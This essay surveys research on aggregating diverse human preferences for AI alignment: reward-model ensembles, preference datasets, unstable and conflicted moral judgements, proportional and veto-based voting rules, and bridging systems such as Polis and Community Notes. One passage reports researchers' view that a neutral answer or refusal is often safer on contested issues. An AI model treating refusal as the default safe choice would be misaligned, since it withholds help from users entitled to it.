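For a single prompt with *m* responses, a perfectly calibrated ensemble with at most *m*(*m* − 1)/2 + 1 members always exists. But Halpern and colleagues prove that, even when the table is known exactly, no algorithm can find one in polynomial time unless P = NP. That would mean every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Such an algorithm could also determine whether a given table can come from any population with consistent rankings, which they show is NP-hard.

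An ensemble can be approximately calibrated with few members. Suppose an ensemble consists of the true reward functions of *k* people chosen at random, each with a weight of 1/*k*. If a share *p* of the population prefers A to B, the ensemble's share has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*, which is at most 1/(4*k*). Some ensemble of 25 members therefore has an average squared error of at most 0.01, or a typical error of ten percentage points, however large the population is. This proves that a good small ensemble exists, but nobody can build it this way because people's true reward functions are unknown.

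Halpern and colleagues build each ensemble one member at a time. They train the first member to match the observed shares, train the next on the remaining errors, readjust all the weights and repeat. They built ensembles of up to eight members for each of four datasets. Three datasets contained human judgements, averaging 3.5 to 7.6 per pair, and the fourth contained votes from ten other reward models. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four members had a lower error than any single model could achieve by always backing one response in each pair. The gains tapered off at around six members.

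That benchmark is easy to beat. In one dataset the average majority was 63%, so even the best model of this kind, which always predicts the majority's choice, misses the true share by 37 points on average. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can do better if the developer uses its predicted probabilities and not only its ranking. The target is also noisy, because with four annotators and a true split of 50–50, the observed share is typically off by 25 points.

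A calibrated ensemble could contain members with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove a limit on how much weight such members can have, but the limit is weak on contested questions because it depends on how often even the best single model disagrees with people. If that model disagrees with people 30% of the time, the theorem allows up to half the weight on members that disagree with people more than 90% of the time.

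The trained members were much milder than that. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five members of one ensemble all chose cautious, neutral answers that differed mainly in tone and emphasis. The same language model had generated all the candidate answers, so the members may have had few real differences in values to choose between.

### Data that record who answered

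Modelling people or groups separately requires data that link each answer to a person. The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links the ratings of 1,500 people from 75 countries to a survey of their backgrounds and stated preferences. The participants held 8,011 conversations, many about values or controversial topics, with 21 language models. In the researchers' case studies, conclusions about which language models people prefer depended on who was in the sample.

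PRISM is better for comparing kinds of people than for modelling individuals, because it contains only about five conversations per person. It is also poorly suited to calibrated ensembles. Halpern and colleagues note that in datasets of this type, people often each rate a different set of responses, so nobody can calculate what share of people prefer one response to another. They used PRISM only as a source of prompts.

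Community Alignment, a dataset that researchers at Meta and elsewhere released in 2025, contains almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries. The researchers first surveyed 15,000 people and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. If both answers in a pair express much the same values, people with opposite values may choose the same one, or choose on style, which makes it hard to learn how they disagree. The researchers therefore prompted a model to write answers that differed from one another. Reward models trained on comparisons of such answers learned more about how people's preferences differ.

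The two datasets strongly suggest that carelessness doesn't explain most disagreement between annotators, but they don't show that people fall into a few natural groups. A country or an age group can have a distinct average and still contain nearly the full range of opinion.

### From separate models to one decision

Even with perfect models of the 51 and the 49, the assistant would state a view under majority voting and give the balanced summary under Borda's rule. Halpern and colleagues describe other ways to use an ensemble. The assistant could pick a member at random according to the weights, and would then state a view 51% of the time. It could show every member's answer or merge the answers into one. It could also use the member that best fits each user, which would give everyone their favourite answer but risk creating echo chambers, one of their reasons for keeping ensembles small.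 They think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues than any answer that mirrors the population.

Knowing exactly how much each person values each option would not determine which options society should accept either. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) assume that everyone's utilities are known, along with which options each person finds acceptable. They still have to balance several principles, such as requiring enough support and protecting minorities. Requiring enough support also means choosing a threshold. If the 51 find both stating a view and the balanced summary acceptable, and the 49 accept only the balanced summary, a threshold of 50% lets the assistant do either, while a threshold of 60% rules out stating a view. More accurate models of the two camps would not help to choose between these thresholds.

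## Conflicting values within one person

Most of the models above assign each person one utility for each option and treat any inconsistency in their answers as noise. One way to check this assumption is to ask people the same question more than once.

### The same choice on different days

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to choose which of two fictional patients should receive a donated kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each session. The patients differed in features such as time on the waiting list and the years of life they stood to gain. Six pairs appeared in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of patients and features so that participants were less likely to recognise the repeated pairs.

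The larger of their two studies analysed responses from 52 people. On the three repeated pairs with an obvious answer, people departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time. On the other three, which divided the participants, they did so 12% to 14% of the time. Only five people answered every repeated pair the same way each time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study of 404 people who completed three to five sessions. The average rates of change were about 6% to 20%, and were higher for pairs that involved more trade-offs.

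These figures understate how often two of a person's answers conflict. Someone who chooses the same patient eight times out of ten departs from their usual choice 20% of the time, but two of their ten answers picked at random will differ 36% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers and found that people changed their answers more often when the two patients had similar scores. A single utility with some noise would produce the same pattern, so changed answers alone don't rule one out. Haste does not seem to be the cause, because people spent longer on the answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one pair). The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either, because one of the obvious pairs differed on five features, just like the three difficult ones.

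The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person made the same prediction for 80% of pairs, compared with 89% for an artificial participant who followed a fixed rule. Models of two different people, each trained on all of that person's sessions, matched on 73%. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide. But the artificial participant never made a mistake, so random errors by real participants could account for some of the gap. The 73% is also not quite comparable with the other figures, because the models behind it had more data.

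### Reasons for wavering

In the carbon example, suppose someone wavers between the answer that states a view and the balanced summary. They may be indifferent, because nothing they care about depends on the choice. They may be uncertain, for example about whether an assistant's opinions influence voters. Or they may be conflicted, because they care a lot about both candour and even-handedness. An organiser can safely let other people decide for the indifferent person and can give the uncertain person more information. The conflicted person loses something important either way, and more information may not help them choose.

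Two options are incomparable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Incomparability concerns the options rather than anyone's state of mind, so a person can feel torn between options that are comparable.

Interviews about kidney allocation show both uncertainty and conflict. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports that four participants wanted more information before making a firm judgement. It notes that people who fill such gaps with different assumptions on different days will answer inconsistently. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* re-examined 20 interviews and found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of them. One participant had to choose between a patient with a dependent who would gain 10 years of life and a patient without dependents who would gain 20. The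 participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," which suggests they were not indifferent between the two patients.

### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument for incomparability uses a slightly improved option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Call the legal career A, the musical career B, and a slightly better version of the legal career A+. The argument has three premises:

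1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ would then be better than B, which contradicts the third premise. So A is neither better than B, nor worse than B, nor equally good.

Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang argues that they can be comparable in a fourth way, called being "on a par". One of Chang's examples is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, in which each is slightly less creative than the one before. The last is clearly less creative than Mozart, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks that one small step along a single dimension cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor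 in the series, including Michelangelo. Arguments built from many small steps need care, however, because losing one hair never seems to make someone bald, but losing all of them does.

The main reply to the small-improvement argument is that "better" may be a vague word with borderline cases, as "bald" is. If the legal and musical careers are a borderline case, it is neither true nor false that one is better, so the first premise is not true. A small pay rise would leave them a borderline case, which explains why people hesitate to call A+ better than B. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects on these grounds that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness. The philosopher John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness rules out incomparability, but his argument depends on a principle to which other philosophers have offered many counterexamples. The weaker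 objection seems sound to me, but it shows only that the small-improvement argument is inconclusive, so its conclusion may still be true.

A survey can look for the pattern without settling this dispute. Suppose a person picks A over B half the time, A+ over A 95% of the time, and A+ over B about half the time. The Bradley–Terry model cannot fit these answers, because if A and B have the same utility, A+ should beat both equally often.

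### Choices that go in circles

Circular choices would be even harder to reconcile with a single utility. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky offered students pairs drawn from five gambles, which ranged from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents. Tversky showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Eight students, selected because they had seemed inconsistent in an earlier session, saw each pair 20 times. Six of them tended to choose the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours but the better chance when the gambles were far apart, so their usual choices formed a cycle.

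Later researchers doubted that this showed circular preferences. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a more suitable statistical test and found a significant violation for only one of the eight students. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that a person's usual choices can form a cycle even if the person has a consistent ranking at any given moment. The same thing happens in a group divided into three camps, but here one person holds the three rankings at different times. In their own version of the experiment, shifting but consistent rankings could explain the choices of nearly all participants. This weakens the evidence for circular preferences, but a person whose ranking keeps shifting does not have one fixed utility either.

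### Adding up the evidence on each side

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* proposes a model of a person with several priorities, each with a weight, where the weights add up to 1. In any choice, a priority can support either option to some degree or support neither. The model multiplies each priority's support by its weight and keeps a separate total for each option. It then applies two thresholds:

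- If the two totals add up to less than the first threshold, the person is indifferent.
- If they add up to at least that much, but the gap between them is less than a set fraction of their sum, the person is in conflict.
- Otherwise, the person prefers the option with the larger total.

The paper's example of conflict is a runaway trolley that will hit either 1,000 strangers or one's mother. The paper gives no weights for this case, so these weights are invented. Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.5 to saving the larger group, 0.4 to saving family and 0.1 to saving people crossing the track legally. Both thresholds are 0.25.

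| Whom to save | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second | Sum | Gap | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 strangers or one's mother | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Conflict |
| Five strangers crossing legally or five crossing illegally | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Indifference |
| 1,000 strangers or five strangers | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Preference |

In the first row, the gap would have to reach 0.225 (a quarter of 0.9) for the person to have a preference. A model with one utility scale uses only the gap, which is 0.1 in each of the first two rows. With β = 10, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the person will choose the first option 73% of the time in both, although one choice is agonising and the other hardly matters to them. The paper proves that its model reduces to Bradley–Terry and similar models when both thresholds are zero and each case can be judged separately on every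 priority.

The model also reproduces the small-improvement pattern. This person would rather save 1,001 strangers than 1,000, but adding one stranger does not settle whether to save the strangers or their mother. The model makes this pattern easier to understand, though it doesn't show whether the two outcomes are incomparable or the comparison is vague.

### Priorities about the whole rule

Some priorities cannot be applied to each case separately. Suppose a charity has two deliveries of food and two possible recipients, Ann and Bob, and a donor wants them to have equal amounts. The donor wants the first delivery to go to whoever will not get the second. If the donor is asked only about the first delivery, their concern for equality gives no reason to favour either person.

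*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* calls such priorities inseparable. It proves that if a priority's reasons cancel out exactly in every case, no number of comparisons of single cases can show its weight. Suppose the donor gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family a weight of 0.1, and Ann is a relative. The donor's answers will favour Ann for both deliveries, so the fitted rule will give her both. By the donor's own weights, that rule scores 0.10 out of 1, while giving each recipient one delivery scores 0.95.

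Reasons that only partly cancel out can be just as misleading. If the donor wants Ann to get 55% of the food and Bob 45%, the answers may lean slightly towards Ann in every case. The rule that best matches those answers again gives Ann all the food. Proportional shares for different groups and equal treatment of similar cases raise the same problem.

The proof assumes that people judge each case without knowing what happens in the others, but organisers can often give them that information. The food charity in Pittsburgh showed participants how many weeks had passed since each recipient's last donation, so people who cared about sharing food evenly could take that into account. This approach works less well when a rule covers millions of varied cases, as a rule for a language model does. The paper suggests asking people to describe their priorities first and using pairwise comparisons only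 to estimate the weight of each priority.

### Letting people decline to choose

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked two groups about the same 15 pairs of kidney patients. One group had to choose a patient. The other could also say "flip a coin", and did so in 275 of 930 answers (30%).

Analysts often drop undecided answers or count them as half a vote for each side. Neither method reproduced the results of the group that had to choose, where 83% of votes went to the more popular patient in each pair. In the group that could choose a coin flip, that share was 89% when the coin flips were dropped and 77% when they were split.

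For one pair of patients who needed a kidney, 35 people asked for a coin flip, 22 chose one patient and 5 chose the other. If everyone who wanted a coin flip had been indifferent, the more popular patient would have won about 64% of forced choices. The group that had to choose gave that patient 54 of 60 votes. Many people apparently had a leaning but did not think it was a good enough reason to decide who got the kidney. McElfresh and colleagues similarly report that when patients differed only by one alcoholic drink a week, people overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker if they had to choose, but most preferred a coin flip if they could have one.

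The option to flip a coin changed the margins, but the same patient was more popular in both groups for all 15 pairs. The option could change the winner of a closer contest. If 12 of the 51 people who prefer stating a view and 6 of the 49 who prefer the balanced summary declined to choose, the balanced summary would win 43 to 39.

A second study tested several explanations for indecision on 106 people who had asked for a coin flip at least once. For 29 people, the best-fitting explanation was that the options were too close, and for 22 it was that both were attractive. For 30, the best fit was a neural network, which does not explain the indecision. A strict model of conflict, in which people decide only if one patient is better on every feature, was the best fit for nobody. These counts are rough because each model was fitted to only 20 answers per person, but they make it unlikely that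 "undecided" means the same thing for everyone.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* uses simulations to estimate the effect of making people choose when they are undecided. In each of 40 runs, a program tried to learn a simulated person's weights on five features of candidates for some benefit. When undecided, the person flipped a coin, followed their most important priority or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The program used the Bradley–Terry model, which did not match how the person answered. Its errors in the weights were 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. The choices it recommended lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the available utility on average, but 17% to 39% in the worst case.

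Allowing people to report indecision made learning faster. With both thresholds at 0.4, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.34 when undecided answers were discarded. Even when people always resolved their indecision exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the error was 0.16. An undecided answer helps because it sets both an upper and a lower limit on the relative weight of two values. In the trolley example, choosing the strangers shows only that saving more people matters more than family, while reporting conflict shows that neither weight is more than five thirds of the other. Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference barely sped up learning, though the distinction still matters to anyone looking for an acceptable compromise.

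These conditions favour reported indecision, because the simulated people reported it honestly, apart from some noise, and the program had an accurate model of how they answered. Real participants might press an "undecided" button to save effort.

### Noise or a change of mind

Suppose each of the 100 people in the carbon example departs from their usual answer 13% of the time, independently of the others. The balanced summary would then beat stating a view on about 36% of days and tie with it on about 12%. If the changes are noise, the organisers can ask everyone several times and use each person's usual answer. But if people are changing their minds for good reasons, their usual answer may be one they no longer accept.

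Keswani and colleagues looked for signs of both by grouping participants by the stability of their answers and of the models fitted to each session. People with stable answers relied on fewer features over time, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or perhaps because they were getting tired. Another 55 people had unstable answers but stable models. They weighed many features throughout, which suggests that they found many of the choices close.

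The largest group, 153 people, was unstable on both measures. The weights they gave to different features appeared to keep shifting, but random answers would also shift the fitted weights. The measure of this shifting adds up the changes between sessions, so it can never fall. Models trained on each person's own answers had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for this group than for people who were stable on both measures.

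Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone do not show why a person's answers changed, and they recommend asking for reasons. In the interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, two participants changed their view on whether a patient's dependents should count when the interviewer asked them to explain that view. This looks more like a change of mind than noise, although the participants might not have changed their view if nobody had asked.

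## Protecting minorities and representing groups

Even if each of the 100 people gives a settled and considered answer, majority rule leaves the 49 with the answer they rank last. Someone who objects to this may want each group's favourite options to get a share of the outcome proportional to the group's size. Or they may want a group to be able to block what it finds intolerable, or want options that have support in every group. These demands can conflict. In the carbon example, proportional shares would have the assistant state a view about half the time, while a veto for the 49 would stop it from ever stating one.

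### Proportional shares

The simplest way to give proportional shares is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows their first choice. A table of pairwise preferences usually doesn't reveal first choices, so *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* estimates them. People who rank an option first prefer it in every pairwise contest, so their share can't exceed the option's lowest share in any contest. The paper's rule chooses each option with probability proportional to that lowest share.

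In the carbon example, the lowest shares are 51% for stating a view, 49% for the balanced summary and 0% for declining. They add up to 100%, so they are also the probabilities, and they exactly match the percentages of people who ranked each option first. The same happens in the cyclic group, where the rule gives 35%, 33% and 32%.

The paper introduces two requirements. The first, population-proportional alignment, requires each option's probability to be at least some positive fraction, α, of the share of people who rank it first. The second limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Under the paper's rule, a group with a share *w* of the population can never push its favourite's probability above (1 + *w*)/2. For a tenth of the population, this limit is 55%, but the limit in a particular case is often lower. The 49 could not raise the balanced summary's probability above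 49%, whatever preferences they reported.

No rule can meet the proportionality requirement and always choose the Condorcet winner, so the paper adds a setting that shifts probability towards the options whose lowest share is highest. In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the most proportional setting gave every group's favourite film at least 49% of its proportional share, while standard reward modelling and Nash learning gave some groups nothing. But the proportional rule's pick beat a random film in only 60% of comparisons, compared with 78% for reward modelling. The gains were smaller in language models trained on GPT-4-based judgements of everyday prompts. When the groups differed over style, α was 0.50, compared with 0.38 for a standard method that trains directly on comparisons, and when they differed over the level of expertise, it was 0.14 compared with 0.13.

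The exact match in the carbon example is a lucky case. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two populations whose judgements of six AI models, A to F, produce identical preference tables. In the divided population, 60% rank the models from A to F and 40% rank them in reverse. The mixed population has ten equal groups with different rankings, all of which put F fourth. For every pair of models, 60% of each population prefer the one earlier in the alphabet, so Bradley–Terry ranks the models from A to F in both.

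| Model | Probability under the proportional rule | First choices, divided population | First choices, mixed population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23% | 60% | 50% |
| B | 15% | 0% | 30% |
| C | 15% | 0% | 20% |
| D | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| E | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| F | 15% | 40% | 0% |

The lowest shares now add up to 260%, so the rule has to scale them down. In the divided population, each camp's favourite gets only 38% of its proportional share. In the mixed population, 46% of the probability goes to models that nobody ranks first. A different calculation would not help much, because *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proves that with *M* options, no rule that uses only the table can guarantee every group more than 2/*M* of its proportional share, or a third with six options.

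Haghtalab and colleagues consider leaderboards such as LM Arena's, where users are represented if a favourite of theirs ranks near the top. Suppose users try the top three models, A, B and C. In the mixed population, these include everyone's favourite, but in the divided population they are the three models that 40% of users like least. Replacing C with F would give those users their favourite.

The paper requires lists to be locally stable. A list of *k* models is locally stable if, for every model left off it, at most 1/*k* of users prefer that model to everything on the list. In the divided population, the list of A, B and C fails because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer F to all three. A ranking should pass this test for its top model, its top two, and so on.

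The paper's algorithm builds a list in rounds. Each round computes a lottery over small sets of models that is approximately stable for the users who are still unsatisfied, then picks the set from that lottery that satisfies the most of them. A user counts as satisfied if they like their favorite model in the chosen set at least as much as their favorite in roughly a quarter of the lottery's draws. The next round repeats this for the remaining users with a set about half as large. To produce a full ranking, the algorithm makes lists of one, two, four, eight and more models and joins them, leaving out repeats.

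This requires many comparisons per person. The number grows roughly in proportion to *k*, and the program has to choose each user's pairs based on earlier answers. The proven guarantee is also weak, because it limits the dissatisfied share to about 16/*k*, which is no limit for lists of 16 models or fewer.

The algorithm did far better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues took the top 20 models on LM Arena and simulated users whose rankings clustered around the models' rankings in the 20 largest prompt categories. When users within a category mostly agreed, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and top five, while the new rankings passed at every length. They assumed that people's preferences follow the type of prompt, so the results don't show how many real users the current leaderboard leaves out.

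Proportional shares work best when there is something to divide, such as places on a list or answers to many separate questions.

### The power to block

In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed giving every group a veto in proportion to its size. A group can block an option if the share of options that all its members prefer to that option is larger than the share of people outside the group. The options that no group can block form the proportional veto core.

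The rule works as if everyone had an equal amount of veto power and every option took the same amount to remove. The total falls just short of what is needed to remove the whole list, so at least one option always survives. With three options, 34 people out of 100 have enough veto power to remove one. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) recounts Moulin's proof that the core is never empty and that no other rule of this kind leaves a smaller core.

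A slightly stronger veto can block every option. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) gives an example in which one voter ranks three options A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A. Under Moulin's rule, each voter blocks their last choice and B remains. If members of a group only had to prefer the same number of options to the one they block, rather than the same options, the two voters could also jointly block B, because the first prefers A to it and the second prefers C.

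Dong and colleagues adapt Moulin's veto to collective consent, their term for deciding which options belong in an acceptable set. Under their disapproval veto core, a person can help block an option only if they don't approve of it.

Suppose that each camp in the carbon example disapproves only of its last choice. The 49 prefer two of the three options to stating a view. Two thirds of the options is a larger share than the 51% of people outside their camp, so the 49 can block stating a view. The 51 can block declining in the same way. Only the balanced summary is left, because nobody disapproves of it. Stating a view would also have passed a simple majority threshold, and the veto would have allowed it if the 49 had found it tolerable.

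The disapproval veto core has the opposite weakness to majority rule. An option that most people reject can survive, because its opponents can block it only if they agree on enough better ones. Dong and colleagues propose the approval-weighted veto core, which compares the size of the blocking group with the number of people who approve of the option rather than with the whole population. This removes any option that more than half of people disapprove of. It also strengthens minorities slightly. When there are three options, a group that ranks one of them last needs 26 people out of 100 to block it if everyone else approves of it, compared with 34 under Moulin's rule.

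They tested these rules on five datasets. One contains 600 sets of simulated votes, and the other four draw on real people's answers:

| Dataset | Cases | Majority threshold accepts an option that a group could block | Disapproval veto core accepts an option that less than half approve of |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers to ethical prompts | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Surveys during elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
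| Kidney patients | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |

In the simulated votes, the majority threshold accepted an option that a group could block in 115 cases. In the typical election survey, the disapproval veto core accepted options with approval as low as 4%. The approval-weighted version is defined so that it can't make either mistake, and it made neither in any dataset, so the experiments mainly show how often the simpler rules go wrong. The data on AI answers are probably the best guide, because annotators ranked the answers and could flag any as unacceptable. In the kidney data, the researchers inferred approval from the weights people gave to different features of patients.

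A group can veto only a share of the options, so its power depends on which options are listed. If the organisers listed ten wordings of an answer that states a view, alongside the other two answers, the 49 could block at most five of the ten under the disapproval veto core. The approval-weighted version would let them block all ten, but smaller groups could still lose power when one answer is listed in many wordings.

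A veto is easiest to defend when the option would harm the people who block it, but some groups want to restrict what others do. Some of the 49 may not want an AI's opinion on carbon taxes themselves, while others don't want anybody to have it. Their ballots look the same, and either way the veto also denies the 51 an answer. Letting each user turn opinions off would satisfy people who object only to receiving them. Proportional shares don't solve the problem either. If a tenth of people wanted the assistant to refuse all questions about contraception, a proportional lottery would refuse a tenth of everybody's questions. Someone has to decide in advance which matters a group may veto, and they can't work that out from the votes.

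### Support across groups

Polis is an online consultation tool whose participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, rather than making pairwise judgements, and can add statements of their own. It identifies bridging statements, which people support even though they otherwise disagree. Polis informed Taiwan's rules on ride-sharing, and Anthropic has used it to draft principles for a language model.

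Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote. It estimates each group's rate of agreement with a statement as (agrees + 1)/(votes + 2), then multiplies the rates to get the statement's score. If the 100 people vote on whether each of the three answers is acceptable, and Polis finds the two camps, the balanced summary scores 0.96 and the other two answers score about 0.02 each.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the official description of this score, presents it as a defence against the tyranny of the majority and notes that one small, united group can keep a statement's score low. This power barely depends on the group's size. Suppose Polis divides 100 people into groups of 90 and 10. A statement that all of the 90 support and all of the 10 oppose scores 0.08. A statement that only 40% of each group supports scores 0.17, so it ranks higher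 although most people in both groups reject it. Under Moulin's rule, ten of the 100 people could not block any of three options. If the ten want to restrict everyone else, the Polis score therefore helps them much more than Moulin's rule does.

Remesh, a platform similar to Polis, scores a statement by its lowest agreement rate in any group instead of the product of the groups' rates. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) show how the two scores differ in *The Structure of Bridging*. Suppose 60 people approve of a statement in a population with groups of 70 and 30. Remesh's score is highest when 60% of each group approves. Polis's is highest when 30 people from each group approve, which is everyone in the smaller group but 43% of the larger one.

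Both scores depend on how the analyst defines the groups. If an analyst divided the 100 people into two age groups of 50, with the camps evenly spread between them, the Polis score for stating a view would rise from 0.02 to 0.26 without anyone changing their vote. Sometimes the relevant groups are obvious, as in the dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders described in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025). The researchers looked for statements with high agreement in every predefined group, but they also added a second set of statements, chosen by a method that learns the divisions from the votes.

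Polis also derives its groups from the votes, but the software's design affects the result. It fills each missing vote with the statement's average, places participants on a two-dimensional map and divides the map into clusters. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) points out that the mapping method was not designed for yes-or-no data. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations and found that the software always produces two to five groups, so it divides people even if they have no real camps. It also starts each update from the previous grouping, so the final groups depend on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations. Gelauff does not claim that the new groupings are better, but if a convener reports that the public has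 two camps, that division may be an artifact of the software.

Blair and colleagues split participants by every statement in turn, into those who approve of it and those who don't, rather than relying on one fixed division. For each split, they measure how well the statement they are scoring does on both sides, and the average over all splits is its bridging score. In one version, this amounts to taking every pair of people who approve of the statement and adding up how often the two disagree about the others. In their tests, missing votes disturbed these scores much less than they disturbed Polis's scores. But every split counts equally, so a complaint submitted in ten versions counts ten times.

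### Community Notes

Community Notes lets users of the social network X write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and rate one another's notes as helpful or not. It originally decided by majority rule which notes were helpful, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). In March 2022 it began to require helpful ratings from people with different points of view.

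The system predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as

μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here μ is a constant, *i*ᵤ measures how generous the rater is, and *i*ₙ measures how helpful the note seems regardless of viewpoint. The numbers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a line that the system learns from the ratings. The product of *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side of zero. Whether a note is published depends mainly on *i*ₙ.

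Suppose equally generous raters sit at −1 and +1 on this line, and one side rates a note 1 (helpful) while the other rates it 0. If we ignore the penalties that keep the estimates small, the model sets μ + *i*ₙ to 0.5, and the viewpoint term accounts for the rest. The result is the same if the note's supporters outnumber its opponents by four to one, although the note would then get 80% in a majority vote. A note that both sides rate 0.75 gets a value of 0.75.

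Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted this model to 212.9 million ratings. X had published 10.85% of the notes in their data, but the rate was 27% for notes about scams and under 7% for notes about immigration or about Israel and Gaza. *Community Notes* (2025) warns that bridging may neglect contentious claims that are verifiably true or false, which are often the ones where a correction would matter most. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that displayed notes can later disappear, more often from posts by left-leaning authors than from posts by right-leaning ones.

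Using a single line is also an analyst's choice. When Andreou and Sirivianos added a second dimension, the model's error on ratings left out of training fell by 6%, while a third reduced it by only 0.3%. They interpret the first dimension as left against right and the second as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 72% of those that were also neutral on the second dimension, but only 12% of those that divided people most on it. Some of the more divisive notes may have been less helpful. Even with the second dimension added, X would not publish them under the current rule, because their *i*ₙ would stay low. The second dimension would show that left and right agreed about these notes while people who trust institutions disagreed with people who don't, and X would have to decide which kind of agreement to require.

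Small groups can also lose out because too few of their members take part. X published 7.8% of notes written in Greek script, which typically had half as many ratings as other notes. After adjusting for the number of ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos put the figure at 11.7%, close to the overall rate. Recruiting more Greek-speaking raters would probably help more than changing the formula.

### Options that everyone accepts and few people like

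Options that nobody minds most easily win approval across groups. In Gelauff's 119 conversations, 82% of the statements with at least ten votes from others drew more agreement than disagreement, so agreement alone does little to distinguish between statements. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that the most widely approved points may be less relevant, and that a measure of consensus should also account for how much an issue matters to the discussion.

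Suppose the assistant could also reply to the carbon question with a bare list of links. All 100 people find the links acceptable, but 99 of them prefer the balanced summary. The other person, one of the 49, disapproves of the summary. Polis would then score the links at 0.96 and the balanced summary at 0.94. One of Dong and colleagues' principles is stricter. If any option has unanimous approval, it rules out every option that doesn't, so one objection would eliminate the balanced summary. This situation may be common, since 175 of the 319 ethical prompts had at least one answer that everyone accepted.

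Proportional shares favour people's first choices, so the links would get only about 1% of the probability, while stating a view would get about half, including in conversations with the 49.

Without the unanimity principle, the veto core would rule out both stating a view and declining, leaving the balanced summary and the links. The organisers could then choose between these two by a pairwise vote, which the balanced summary would win by 99 to 1.

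## Choosing the options, the pairs and the participants

In the last example, adding a bare list of links as another option pushed the balanced summary into second place on Polis. The organisers of a consultation make choices like this before anyone answers, and these choices matter as much as the voting rule.

### Letting participants add options

A fixed list of answers can miss most of what people would have said. Salganik and Levy describe a 1979 experiment in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked what people value in a job. Almost everyone who was shown five answers picked one of them, but when the question was open, nearly 60% gave an answer outside the five.

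All Our Ideas, the site behind New York's consultation, lets participants add their own ideas to the list, a format its creators call a wiki survey. The organisers supply the first ideas and decide which of the participants' ideas to add, and the site pairs them at random. The mayor's office started with 25 ideas and approved 244 of the 464 that respondents submitted.

Participants contributed eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas. The top idea was to ban fracking in the area that supplies the city's drinking water. An official said the office would have written something vaguer about protecting the watershed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ran a similar survey on education in 2010, and participants contributed seven of the top ten ideas.

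These results are less impressive than they sound, because participants' ideas made up 91% of New York's final list and 81% of the OECD's. Ten ideas drawn at random would have included about nine from participants in New York and eight at the OECD. Participants' ideas scored lower on average than the organisers' own, but there were many more of them and their quality varied more, so they included most of the best ideas and some of the worst. The organisers also kept a lot of control over the lists. New York excluded 220 submissions and the OECD excluded 303 as duplicates or inappropriate.

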